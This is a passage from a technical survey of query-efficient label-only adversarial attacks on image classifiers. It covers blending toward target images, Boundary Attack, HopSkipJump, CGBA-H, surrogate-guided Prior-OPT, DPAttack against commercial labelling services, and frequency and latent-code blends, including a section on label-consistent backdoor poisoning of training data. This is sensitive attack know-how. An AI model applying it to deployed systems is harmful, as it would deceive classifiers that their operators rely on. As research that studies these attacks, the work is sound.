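The median distances of 80 to 93 given earlier for four label-only attacks come from a comparison that also included TEA and covered four networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG16 and the transformer ViT). TEA needed 251 queries on average to reduce the distance between the pictures by 60%, while the next fastest attack needed 845.

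The table shows median L2 distances on ResNet-50. The AHA attack uses the results of past queries to choose new ones. From 1,000 queries on, the last column shows TEA followed by CGBA-H.

| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | CGBA-H | AHA | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.8 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 73.2 |
| 200 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 75.3 | 59.7 |
| 602 | 87.2 | 66.8 | 61.2 | 45.6 |
| 1,000 | 86.8 | 58.8 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
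| 5,000 | 83.3 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 18.3 |
| 20,000 | 79.6 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.0 |

These distances also indicate how far apart the pictures were at the start. TEA's median distance was about 56 after 251 queries, and AHA's was about the same after 845. If 56 is 40% of the original distance, the pictures began about 140 apart, close to the estimate of 148 for unrelated photographs.

TEA's advantage is almost gone after 5,000 queries, so the edges mainly help an attacker early on. The early advantage was smaller on ViT, where TEA had a median of 54.9 after 200 queries and AHA had 58.9. The gap had widened by 1,000 queries, when TEA combined with CGBA-H had a median of 38.5 and AHA had 49.5.

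Choosing among several target images may help as much as keeping the edges. Reza and colleagues reduced the distance from 85 to about 55 in roughly 130 queries by testing uniform blends with 50 target images. TEA took about 250 queries to reach the same distance with a single target image. The two experiments used different image pairs, so the comparison is rough. An attacker could also combine the two methods by first selecting a good target image and then fading everything except its edges.

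### Where masks help little

Masks work poorly when the evidence for a class is spread evenly over the picture. A honeycomb or a chain-link fence fills the whole frame with one pattern, so a region with a tenth of the squared distance holds about a tenth of the evidence. By the formula above, blending only that region needs a perturbation √0.1/0.1 ≈ 3.2 times as long as blending everything. If the full blend reaches the target class at λ* = 0.5, copying only that region does not reach it.

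An L∞ limit removes most of the benefit of blending only part of the image, even when the evidence is concentrated, because leaving the other pixels untouched does not by itself reduce the largest change. A region with a share e of the evidence needs a blend weight of λ*/e, which usually makes its largest change bigger than that of a uniform blend. A mask can still help if it leaves out pixels that count against the target class or positions with the greatest contrast. In the three-pixel example, leaving out the third pixel lowers the L∞ distance from 0.15 to 0.105. Copying pixels at full weight is much worse, because under a limit of 8/255 the attacker could copy only target values within 8 levels of the original ones.

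Strict L2 limits also rule out all but tiny copied patches. At 224 × 224, a limit of 3.5 allows an attacker to replace about 28 pixels of typical contrast, roughly a 5 × 5 square. The equivalent limit at 32 × 32 is 0.5, which does not allow replacing even one such pixel. Under these limits, attackers can use a mask only to choose where to blend weakly, or as the starting point for a longer search.

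Patches have another disadvantage on very small pictures. The object often fills most of a CIFAR-10 picture, so cutting away the background reduces the distance only slightly, and a shrunken copy of the object may be too coarse to recognise. Searching pixel by pixel is easier, however, because a full pass of Pointwise over 32 × 32 pixels takes at most 1,024 queries, about a fiftieth of the number for a 224 × 224 picture.

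## Shrinking the perturbation after the label has changed

The plain blend stops at the crossing point, usually with a visible perturbation. Stronger label-only attacks use thousands more queries to move the image closer to the source while keeping the label t. Most start at the crossing point because small changes to the image there can change its label, which gives the attack information it can't get elsewhere on the line.

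### What labels reveal near the boundary

On the boundary, about half of all small random changes keep the label t, whereas elsewhere on the line small changes almost never alter the label. A change that keeps the label t points towards the target side of the boundary, so the results of many changes together indicate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. If the boundary is flat, the shortest perturbation points along the normal.

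The attacker has to be very close to the boundary for this to work. In a 224 × 224 picture, a random change moves the picture along the normal by only about 1/388 of the change's length. In the earlier example with pictures 100 apart, ten halvings left the blend 0.09 beyond the crossing, so a random change would need a length of about 35 to cross back. After 20 halvings, the blend is within 0.0001 of the crossing, and a length of 0.04 is enough. Later refinement therefore depends on the last halvings, even though they barely shorten the plain blend's perturbation.

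### The Boundary Attack

In 2017, Brendel and colleagues presented the Boundary Attack as the first effective label-only attack on networks for natural photographs. It makes no estimate of the normal. It guesses at random and keeps the guesses that preserve the label. A targeted run starts from a real picture of class t. If r is the current distance from the source image, each round works as follows:

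1. Draw a random change and scale it to a small fraction a of r. Project the result back onto the sphere of radius r around the source image, so that the picture moves sideways and its distance stays the same.
2. Query the classifier. If the label is no longer t, discard the change and draw another.
3. If the label is still t, move the picture towards the source image by a small fraction b of r and query again. Keep the new picture if it still has the label t.

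The sideways step is necessary because a picture on the boundary usually loses the target label as soon as it moves straight towards the source image. A sideways step that keeps the label tends to move the picture further into the target class, and the inward step then moves it back towards the boundary, closer to the source image.

The attack adjusts a and b as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of the sideways steps keep the label. A much lower share means that the boundary bends within that length, so the attack reduces a. If the share is near half or higher, the attack increases a. It adjusts b in the same way, based on how often the inward step succeeds. As the picture approaches the source image, b has to shrink, and the attack has converged when b reaches zero.

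Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. The target was the next class in the numbering for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a random class for ImageNet. The table gives their median squared distances converted to L2 distances on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Dataset | Carlini and Wagner, with gradients | Boundary Attack, labels only | Difference |
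|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.94 | 2.26 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 5% |
| ImageNet (VGG-19) | 0.93 | 1.22 | 32% |

Given enough queries, an attacker who sees only labels can thus do almost as well as one who can compute gradients. The 1.2 million queries mentioned earlier were for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, Brendel and colleagues describe a single example, in which an image had to look like a tiger cat while keeping the label "dalmatian". After about 10,000 queries, people could clearly see a cat and no trace of the dog.

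The starting point seems to matter little when an attack runs for a very long time. Ten untargeted runs on the same image produced only two different perturbations, which were similar in size. If targeted attacks behave the same way, starting from a good blend reduces the number of queries but hardly changes the final distance.

### Making better guesses

A uniformly random guess is a poor one in 150,528 dimensions. *Guessing Smart* (2019), by Thomas Brunner and colleagues, keeps the Boundary Attack's accept-or-reject rule but draws the sideways steps from a narrower set of directions. It uses three biases, which an attacker can combine:

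- **Low frequencies.** The attack draws smooth patterns called Perlin noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, because networks tend to be more sensitive to such patterns than to independent noise at each pixel.
- **Masks.** The attack makes larger changes where the current picture still differs from the source image, and small ones where little remains to be removed.
- **Surrogate gradients.** The attack mixes each random direction with the gradient of a surrogate model. The recommended weight for the gradient is 0.3. At a weight of 1, the sideways step becomes an ordinary gradient step on the surrogate.

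According to Reza and colleagues, the Perlin noise helped most. It also uses the fewest resources of the three, since it needs neither a surrogate model nor a record of the remaining differences.

### Blending first, then following a surrogate

Curls & Whey, also from 2019, takes nearly all of its directions from a surrogate model. Shi and colleagues argue that a targeted attack that starts at the source image and repeatedly follows the surrogate's gradient towards class t almost never reaches class t in the attacked model, because two models' boundaries lie in different places and their gradients can even be perpendicular.

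They therefore find a blend x(λ) that the attacked model already labels t, and compute the surrogate's gradient there. The first step still starts from the source image:

x₁ = x_s − α∇J(x(λ))

Here J is the surrogate's loss for class t, which falls as the surrogate's probability for t rises, and α is the step size. The first step takes its direction from the gradient at the blend, which belongs to the target class, but does not carry over the blend's large perturbation. Later steps use the gradient at the current picture.

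The "Curls" part of the attack varies the path by first moving against the usual direction and then turning round. It uses the attacked model's scores to decide when to turn, so the attack needs more than label-only access. The "Whey" part removes unnecessary noise afterwards by halving groups of equal pixel changes and then setting a random 1% of the changes to zero. It undoes any reduction that makes the attack fail.

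Shi and colleagues tested targeted attacks between four networks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 pictures in 200 classes. These are the ranges of median L2 distances when the surrogate and the attacked model differed:

| Attack | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Surrogate gradients from the source image | 80–83 |
| Pointwise | 40 |
| Boundary Attack | 31–32 |
| Plain blend | 24–27 |
| Curls & Whey | 7–11 |

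The distances of 80 or more mostly reflect failed attacks. Curls & Whey reduced the plain blend's perturbation by more than half in every pairing, but Shi and colleagues did not run the targeted attack without the blend, so the blend's share of the improvement is unclear. The plain blend also beat the Boundary Attack, probably because the query budget was small. The Boundary Attack starts at the target image and needs many small steps to cover the distance that a blend covers in about ten queries.

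### HopSkipJump repeats the blend in every round

The Boundary Attack discards what it learns from a rejected guess. *HopSkipJumpAttack* uses both kinds of answer to estimate the normal, and comes in versions for L2 and L∞ distance. Its L2 version repeats three steps, starting from a picture y with the label t:

1. **Blend.** Bisect the line between y and the source image to find a boundary point x_b = (1 − λ)x_s + λy.
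2. **Estimate the normal.** Add N small random changes z_1, …, z_N to x_b, one at a time. Let φ_i be +1 if the classifier answers t to the i-th picture and −1 otherwise. In the form that Reza and colleagues give, the estimate is

   n̂ = Σφ_i z_i / ‖Σφ_i z_i‖

3. **Step.** Move from x_b along n̂ into the target class, and call the result y.

The estimator adds the changes that kept the label and subtracts those that did not. The components along the boundary largely cancel out, while the components along the normal add up.

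In the first round of HopSkipJump, y is the target image and step 1 is exactly the blending attack. Each later round runs the same bisection but replaces the target image with a picture in a more favourable direction, so the whole attack is a series of blends.

The three-pixel example shows the gain when the estimate is perfect. The plain blend's perturbation has length 0.235 and is about 60° from the normal. In round k, HopSkipJump takes a step of length r/√k, where r is the current perturbation's length. The first step, of length 0.235, halves the angle to 30°, and bisecting back toward the source image reduces the perturbation to 0.135. The second round reduces it to 0.122, close to the minimum of 0.117.

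For photographs, the estimate is far from perfect. In an analysis of *Sign-OPT*, which adds up random directions in a similar way, Ma and colleagues derive how well N random directions at right angles to each other recover a gradient in d dimensions. If γ is the cosine between the estimate and the true direction, then

E[γ²] = (1/d) · (1 + 2(N − 1)/π)

With N = 100 and d = 150,528, the typical cosine is 0.021, which is eight times better than a single random guess but still corresponds to an angle of almost 89°. HopSkipJump increases N in proportion to √k to improve the estimate as the attack progresses. If it starts with 100 queries, the first 1,000 queries cover about five rounds.

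HopSkipJump's need for high precision can also be a problem. *PopSkipJump* reports that its settings include random changes of length r/d, where r is the length of the perturbation and d is the number of pixel values, and a bisection tolerance smaller by a factor of √d. For a perturbation of length 85, the random changes have a length of about 0.0006, or roughly a millionth per pixel value. Storing the picture with 8-bit pixels would erase almost all of this change. Against a system that accepts only ordinary image files, the attacker must therefore use much larger random changes, which follow a curved boundary less closely.

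### Searching along a semicircle

HopSkipJump shrinks targeted perturbations much more slowly than it should if the boundary were flat. Carlini and Wagner's attack found a median perturbation of 0.93 on VGG-19. For a flat boundary at that distance, the formula above gives about 14 after 1,000 random queries and 3.2 after 20,000. Reza and colleagues measured medians of 65 and 7.1 for HopSkipJump on the closely related VGG16. The estimate is rough, but the gap is largest early on, when the perturbed image is still far from the source image.

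Later attacks replace the step and straight bisection with a search along a curve. SurFree, which Maho, Furon and Le Merrer published in 2021, and CGBA, from 2023, both choose a flat plane that contains the source image and the current boundary point. In this plane they draw a semicircle whose diameter is the line between these two points. If r is the length of that line, a point on the semicircle at an angle ψ from it, seen from the source image, lies at a distance of

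r cos ψ

from the source image. Every other point on the semicircle is therefore closer than the current boundary point. At 45° the distance is 0.71r, and at 67.5° it is 0.38r.

If the boundary is flat, it crosses the semicircle at one point besides the end of the diameter that already lies on it. By Thales' theorem, the lines from this point to the two ends of the diameter meet at a right angle. One line runs along the boundary, so the other, which runs to the source image, is perpendicular to the boundary. The search therefore finds the boundary point nearest the source image in the whole plane, even if the estimate that defined the plane was poor.

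SurFree chooses the plane at random and uses no queries to estimate the normal. CGBA estimates the normal first and uses it to choose the plane. It tests angles of 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on until the picture loses the label, then bisects the angle. With an exact normal, CGBA would solve the three-pixel example in one round, whereas HopSkipJump's first round reaches 0.135.

Reza and colleagues traced the boundary in such planes for five untargeted and five targeted attacks. The untargeted boundaries were nearly flat, while the targeted ones curved strongly around a narrow region of the target class. In such a region, CGBA's large angles overshoot, and its search can end at a boundary point far from the best one.

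CGBA-H, the variant of CGBA for targeted attacks, uses a more conservative search. If θ is the angle between the current perturbation and the estimated normal, it tests the angles θ/2, θ/4, θ/8 and so on until the classifier outputs the target label t. It then runs a binary search along the straight line from that point to the source image, where each point is a blend of the two images.

### What the extra queries buy

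The table shows median L2 distances from Reza and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50. The targeted attacks used 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures, and the untargeted attack used 1,000 single pictures. The targeted attacks all started from the plain blend's distance of about 85.

| Queries | HopSkipJump | CGBA | CGBA-H | CGBA-H, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64.3 | 79.0 | 56.0 | 5.8 |
| 2,500 | 51.5 | 63.6 | 36.9 | 2.7 |
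| 5,000 | 34.6 | 41.7 | 21.8 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 17.7 | 17.3 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| 20,000 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

CGBA-H removes about a third of the blend's perturbation in 1,000 queries, three quarters in 5,000 and 95% in 20,000. It needs between 7,500 and 10,000 queries to meet an L2 limit of 12 in half of all cases. After 20,000 queries, it still narrowly misses a limit of 3.5, the equivalent of the usual CIFAR limit, whereas the untargeted attack meets that limit within 2,500.

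CGBA makes the least progress in its first thousand queries, barely improving on the blend. It catches up with HopSkipJump at around 10,000 queries. Reza and colleagues attribute this to the boundary looking flatter from the source image once the attack has found a closer boundary point.

HopSkipJump's figures here contradict the earlier comparison with TEA, where its median was 79.6 after 20,000 queries. Ma and colleagues measured a mean of 8.9 on a ViT, also after 20,000 queries, which agrees with the results from Reza's group. The earlier table probably understates HopSkipJump's performance.

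Ma's group also adapted SurFree to targeted attacks, although Reza and colleagues describe it as untargeted only. On the ViT, its mean distance was 70.3 after 1,000 queries and 9.2 after 20,000, compared with 61.5 and 8.9 for HopSkipJump. Searching in random planes therefore slowed the attack at first but made little difference by 20,000 queries. This pattern does not hold for every network, since SurFree's mean distance on Inception-v4 was still 23 after 20,000 queries.

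Restricting the search to low frequencies can speed up refinement and later stop it. By the formula for random directions, reducing the number of dimensions by a factor of 16 makes the typical cosine four times as large, provided that the normal lies within the remaining dimensions. Reza and colleagues tested this with CGBA-H on 100 pairs by keeping only the lower frequencies along each side of the picture:

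| Reduction per side | Distance after 1,000 queries | Distance after 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 57.9 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 57.4 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 55.3 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 55.6 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 55.5 | 15.9 |

The strongest reduction in search directions did no harm in the first 1,000 queries, but after 10,000 its perturbation was 66% larger than the smallest one. The attack had presumably discarded directions that would have shrunk the perturbation further.

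### Adding surrogate models to the search

A surrogate model can supply directions without using any queries, but the attacker doesn't know how far to trust them. The biased Boundary Attack gives the surrogate a fixed weight, which helped at first but became a disadvantage later in Ma and colleagues' tests. In untargeted attacks on the ViT, with only the surrogate bias switched on, its mean distance was 22.7 after 1,000 queries, compared with 37.8 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, its mean distance was 8.6, compared with 5.6 for HopSkipJump.

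Ma and colleagues' own method, from July 2025, measures how useful each surrogate is. It builds on *Sign-OPT* and searches over directions v from the source image. As in Cheng and colleagues' earlier work, g(v) is the distance at which the line in direction v reaches the target class. The attack looks for small turns of v that reduce g(v):

1. Find where the line in direction v crosses the surrogate's boundary, and compute the surrogate's gradient there. This gives a suggested turn p.
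2. Add random turns, and adjust all the turns so that they are at right angles to each other.
3. Test each random turn with one query at the current distance. The label shows whether the turn shortens or lengthens the perturbation. Combine the random turns into a single turn q according to these answers.
4. Use bisection to measure how much p and q each change the distance, and weight them accordingly:

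   v* = [(g(v + σp) − g(v))/σ] · p + [(g(v + σq) − g(v))/σ] · q

5. Turn v in the direction opposite to v*, since v* points towards longer distances.

Here σ is a small number, and each additional surrogate adds another term like the first. Ma and colleagues call this method Prior-OPT. Prior-Sign-OPT, a version that uses fewer queries, tests each turn with one query, whether the turn comes from a surrogate or is random.

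In theory, even a mediocre surrogate saves many queries. If the direction it suggests has a cosine of only 0.1 with the true gradient, combining it with 199 random directions typically gives a cosine of about 0.104 on a 224 × 224 image. Random directions alone would need about 2,600 queries to reach the same cosine.

Ma and colleagues tested targeted attacks on GC ViT, another transformer, with ResNet-50 and ConViT as the surrogates. An attack counted as successful if its L2 distance was below about 12.3. The table gives success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images.

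| Queries | Random turns only (*Sign-OPT*) | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT | Surrogates' turns only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| 5,000 | 8.5% | 15.8% | 24.7% | 12.7% |
| 10,000 | 30.2% | 40.2% | 41.0% | 12.7% |
| 20,000 | 61.2% | 66.0% | 60.7% | 12.7% |

The surrogates' turns are the best choice for an attacker with only 1,000 queries, but an attack that uses only these turns hardly improves after 2,000. It can move only in the two directions that come from the surrogates, and it stops when neither shortens the perturbation. Random turns aren't limited to those directions, and by 20,000 queries they do as well as Prior-OPT, so the surrogates mainly speed up the attack.

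Ma and colleagues always targeted the class after the correct one in ImageNet's numbering. Related classes are often next to each other in that numbering, so these targets are probably easier than random ones.

Surrogates helped much more in an untargeted test on CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. With 10,000 queries, five surrogates raised the success rate from 19% to 90%. In a targeted attack, the line that reaches class t in the attacked model may not reach it in the surrogate. The method then has to substitute another class when it computes the surrogate's gradient, which may be why surrogates help less in targeted attacks.

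### Fewer than 100 queries, but only for untargeted attacks

DPAttack, which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, shows that an attack can use far fewer queries when any wrong label is acceptable. It raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount and searches for the best pattern of increases and decreases.

The attack builds its first pattern without any queries. It divides the source image into small blocks and measures how much each frequency varies between them. It generates noise with the same variation and keeps only the sign of each value. Networks tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in the image, so this noise crosses the decision boundary early.

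On ResNet-50, bisecting towards such a pattern gave a mean L2 distance of 29, compared with about 50 for ordinary noise and 55 for a picture of another class. The last figure is for an untargeted blend. Reza and colleagues measured 85 with a chosen label, so requiring a particular class increases the starting distance by more than half.

DPAttack then flips the signs of groups of pixels and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. It groups neighbouring values that have the same sign in the first pattern, whereas earlier attacks split the picture into equal parts regardless of its content. Liu and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how the gradient's signs cluster, DPAttack's grouping matches the true gradient's signs at least as well on average as equal parts do after any number of queries. In their measurements, isolating one region with a uniform sign took about 16 or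 17 splits with equal parts and about one with DPAttack's groups.

With an L∞ limit of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded against ResNet-50 in 55% of cases after 50 queries, 97.5% after 1,000 and 100% after 3,000. ADBA, a 2025 attack and the strongest competitor, succeeded in 22.5% of cases after 50 queries. With the same limit, DPAttack succeeded against four commercial image-labelling services in 75% to 100% of cases, with median query counts of 21 to 23.

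Liu and colleagues expect targeted attacks to remain harder because, as Reza's group found, the target region is narrower and its boundary more curved. The first pattern also cannot steer the image towards a particular class, because it contains the strength of each frequency but not the phase, the alignment of the frequencies that determines where edges and shapes appear. Liu's group suggests taking the phase from a target image.

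## Blending in frequencies, features and generated images

A mask gives each pixel its own blend weight, but the attack still mixes pixel values. An attacker can instead convert both pictures into another representation, mix them there and turn the mixture back into a picture. With an encoder E for the first conversion and a decoder D for the last, the blend is

x(λ) = D((1 − λ)E(x_s) + λE(x_t))

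An equal pixel blend of a boot and a sandal looks like a double exposure. A trained decoder may instead generate a single shoe that resembles both, because it has learned to produce plausible pictures.

A decoder also makes the attack less predictable. At λ = 0 it returns D(E(x_s)), a reconstruction that already differs from the source image. If that difference exceeds the distance limit ε, the attack breaks the limit before mixing in any of the target. At λ = 1 it returns a reconstruction of the target image, which may no longer have the label t. In between, the perturbation is not λ(x_t − x_s), and its size need not grow steadily with λ.

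### Coarse shapes from one picture, fine detail from another

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves carry texture and sharp edges. The transform is linear and can be reversed exactly, so blending the frequencies of two images differs from blending their pixels only if different frequencies get different weights.

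Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *F-mixup* (2020), swap one range of frequencies completely and leave the rest alone:

x = bandstop(x_s) + bandpass(x_t)

The band-stop filter removes the chosen frequency range from the source image, and the band-pass filter keeps only that range of the target image. The perturbation is therefore bandpass(x_t − x_s). High frequencies suit this swap because natural images have little energy there, so the picture changes only slightly, and because networks use fine detail that people barely notice. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that deeper networks rely more on high frequencies. The attack needs only the classifier's top label and aims for any wrong label rather than a chosen one.

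For example, a strip of four grey pixels can be split into a coarse part, which is the average of each half, and fine detail, which is the remainder. The source strip (0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3) has no fine detail. The target strip (0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9) has coarse part (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) and fine detail (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Adding the target's fine detail to the source gives (0.6, 0.8, 0.2, 0.4), which is still bright on the left and dark on the right. The perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.2, compared with 0.51 for a halfway pixel blend.

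The earlier rule for regions also applies to frequency ranges, because the Fourier transform preserves relative distances. Fine detail accounts for 3.8% of the squared distance between the two strips, so mixing in only the fine detail is worthwhile if that detail provides more than about 20% of the evidence for the target class.

Fine detail from a real photograph rarely seems to carry that much. Wang, Shi and Wang (2023), in *LFAA*, separated it by subtracting a blurred copy of each picture. They then gave 1,000 ImageNet pictures the fine detail of a bull mastiff in place of their own:

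| Network | Any wrong label | "Bull mastiff" |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 21.4% | 6.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 40.1% | 0.3% |
| VGG-19 | 35.4% | 1.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 41.5% | 0.4% |
| Inception v3 | 32.5% | 0.9% |

On four of the five networks, fewer than one in twenty errors were "bull mastiff". Many errors may come from the loss of the source image's detail, which weakens the correct class without favouring any other class in particular. A single dog picture is weak evidence, but *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (2022) reports a similar result. Its attack, Hybrid Image Transformation, replaces fine detail with a drawn pattern such as concentric circles. Using a clean target image instead of the pattern did not give an effective targeted attack.

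Wang and colleagues then trained a network on a surrogate model to generate the detail for any requested class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an L∞ limit, its perturbations produced the chosen label in 80% of cases on DenseNet-121, 67% on VGG-19 and 39% on Inception v3. These perturbations can also distort coarse shapes, so the improvement over the plain swap does not come from better fine detail alone.

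A label-only attacker is still guaranteed to reach the target class when searching over the cutoff between low and high frequencies instead of over λ. With the cutoff above the highest frequency, the mixture is the source image. As the cutoff falls to zero, the mixture becomes the target image, and the perturbation never shrinks. *EvolBA* (2024), a label-only attack, lowers the cutoff to find its starting point, but takes the high frequencies from a fractal image. A targeted version would need to take them from a target image.

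### Blending the codes of an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learn together to compress a picture into a code and rebuild it. Schneider and Apruzzese (2022), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks*, use one to give a picture visible characteristics of another. One of their examples is a seller who wants a search engine to mistake a product for a famous brand. Their algorithm goes as far towards the target image as a distance limit η allows, and accepts whatever label results:

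```
CONCEPT BLEND (x_s, x_t, E, D, η)
    low ← 0,  high ← 1
    while high − low > 0.01
        mid ← (low + high) / 2
        x ← D((1 − mid)·E(x_s) + mid·E(x_t))
        if ‖x − x_s‖ < η then low ← mid
        else high ← mid
    return x
```

The search takes seven halvings, and it needs no queries because it measures only distances. The published pseudocode defines the weight as the source image's share, but its update rule works only if the weight is the target image's share, as it is here. A pixel blend doesn't need the search, because λ = η/d.

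Schneider and Apruzzese advise against blending features from one of the attacked classifier's last layers, although the classifier cut off after such a layer is the obvious encoder. These features mainly keep what distinguishes the classes, so a decoder cannot reliably recover other details and may turn a T-shirt with an unusual print plain grey. The reconstruction error then uses up the distance limit before the picture has moved far towards the target image.

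The algorithm uses the classifier's features only to simplify the source image before blending. It passes the image through the classifier's layers and a decoder, which removes unusual details and leaves a more typical picture that the autoencoder can reconstruct better. It then blends the autoencoder's codes for the simplified source image and the target image. A variant simplifies the target image instead.

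The experiments tested attacks on a VGG-11 network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, with about 9,000 random pairs per target class. The limits were 25 and 15, measured on standardised pixel values, so they are not comparable with limits on the 0-to-1 scale. The table shows how many pictures the network still classified correctly and the average remaining distance to the target image.

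| What the attack blends | MNIST, still correct | Distance to target | Fashion-MNIST, still correct | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 8% | 12.4 | 42% | 20.8 |
| Classifier features | 44% | 24.4 | 64% | 27.2 |
| Autoencoder codes, source simplified | 21% | 20.4 | 53% | 25.2 |
| Autoencoder codes, target simplified | 28% | 19.9 | 57% | 25.8 |

The plain pixel blend fooled the classifier most often, but the limits were very generous. A pixel blend lies on the straight line between the source and target images, so its distances to them add up to the distance between them, which averages about 37 on MNIST. The typical MNIST blend was therefore two-thirds target image, and the typical Fashion-MNIST blend about 42%. Blending classifier features on MNIST moved the image just as far from the source but only about 13 closer to the target, compared with 25 for the pixel blend.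 The percentages also count any wrong label as a success, so the targeted success rates may be lower.

The set-up even favoured the encoders, because Schneider and Apruzzese first smoothed every picture with a separate autoencoder. They did this because the reconstruction error for unusual clothes would otherwise have exceeded the limit by itself. An attacker altering a particular photograph would have to count that smoothing as part of the perturbation. The argument for encoders is therefore about appearance, since both pictures are easy to recognise in a pixel blend.

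All four kinds of blend worked about as well on VGG-13 and ResNet-10, which had played no part in making them, as on VGG-11. The share of correct labels differed by at most three percentage points. Blends presumably transfer because they contain real features of the target class, which different networks recognise in similar ways.

### Blending the codes of a generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a generator that turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. During training, a second network tries to tell the generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so an attacker who wants to blend two photographs must first search for their codes. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, use 1,000 steps of gradient descent to find the code z that minimises

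‖x − G(z)‖₂

where G is the generator and x the photograph. They then generate the blend G((1 − λ)z_s + λz_t). The search reproduces the photographs only approximately.

This work concerns poisoned training images, not attacks on a finished classifier. The attacker adds pictures with a small pattern, the trigger, to the training set to try to make the network later give one particular label to any picture with that trigger. The network usually doesn't learn this from correctly labelled pictures, because it can classify them without the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore blended each picture slightly towards another class and kept its original label. The blended picture is harder to classify, so the network relies more on the trigger.

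On CIFAR-10, pixel blends generally produced weaker backdoors than GAN blends, but both produced stronger ones than unblended pictures with the trigger. This ranking is weak evidence about attacks on classifiers that are already trained, because the experiment measured whether the trigger worked on a newly trained network, not which label the blends received. It also did not compare the two kinds of blend at equal pixel distance. Schneider and Apruzzese made that comparison for autoencoders, and the pixel blend did better.

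The way of finding and mixing codes does carry over to attacks on a finished classifier, along with its reconstruction error. Turner and colleagues found that gradient-based perturbations worked better as poison than GAN blends, and suggest this is because the blends look blurry and lack strong features of any class. That explanation may carry over too, since the classifier might give such a picture a third label instead of t.

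Mimicry, a software-testing method from *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024), is closer to a latent blending attack. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN with a separate part of the latent code for each layer of the generator. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mainly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. Mimicry gives each layer its own blend weight, so it can give a car a truck's colours without its shape. It adjusts the weights until the classifier is nearly undecided between two classes. Unlike a label-only attack, it needs the classifier's probabilities, and it targets the second most probable class.

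Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, use bisection on a single weight instead:

1. Generate a picture of the source class and check that the classifier labels it correctly.
2. Choose the rival classes with the highest probabilities and generate a code for each.
3. Move the codes towards the average code w̄ by computing w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄). This step, truncation, makes the pictures more typical but less varied as ψ falls from 1.
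4. Mix the source code with a rival code in selected layers, and bisect for the smallest λ at which the classifier no longer gives the source class.
5. Keep the result only if it is similar enough to the unmixed picture, with an SSIM of at least 0.95 and an L2 distance within a fixed limit.

Human reviewers then confirmed which pictures plausibly belonged to their class. The table shows how many starting codes the method needed for each confirmed error.

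| Dataset | Blend without truncation | Blend with the best truncation setting | Truncation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46 | 11 | 26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21 | 7 | 17 |

Truncation alone is a blend whose target is the average code, with λ = 1 − ψ. It beat the untruncated blend on every dataset, although it used no rival class. Moving towards a typical picture can therefore be enough to cause an error, but the attacker doesn't choose the new label. Each figure is based on only 11 to 25 confirmed errors, so small differences mean little.

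Merabishvili and colleagues also start their tests from generated pictures, whose codes they already know, and measure similarity to those pictures. This avoids the main difficulty of attacking a given photograph, which is that its reconstruction error could exceed the same similarity limits even at λ = 0.

Newer generators offer other ways to blend images. Diffusion models create images by removing noise in many steps, and a diffusion autoencoder adds a code that describes the image. *On Designing Diffusion Autoencoders for Efficient Generation and Representation Learning* (2025) uses binary codes, which cannot be averaged. To move from one image to another, it flips the bits that differ between their codes, one at a time in random order. If k bits differ, j flips correspond to λ = j/k, so an attacker could find a label change by binary search with about log₂ k queries.

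*Sphere Encoder 2* (October 2026) is an image generator that can move a photograph towards an ImageNet class without a target image. It encodes the photograph and repeatedly refines it, conditioned on the chosen class, which turns a raccoon into a red panda and grapes into an indigo bunting. Its developers did not design it as an attack. Even when it only reconstructs a photograph, the result has a waffle-like texture.

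*Sphere Encoder 2* blends two classes by moving along an arc between their codes instead of a straight line. The arc avoids unusually short codes. For example, if the two codes have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, their average has a length of only 0.71, while every point on the arc has length 1.

### When the target image is only a guide

Some attacks use a target image to design a perturbation but do not mix that image into the result. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) presents CD-MTA, a network that takes the source and target images and produces a perturbation within an L∞ limit of 16/255. A pixel blend under this limit could typically contain only about 6% of the target image.

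CD-MTA learns to make a surrogate model's features for the attacked picture x′ resemble its features for the target image. If f(x) stands for the features at a middle layer, the main training loss is

1 − cos(f(x′), f(x_t))

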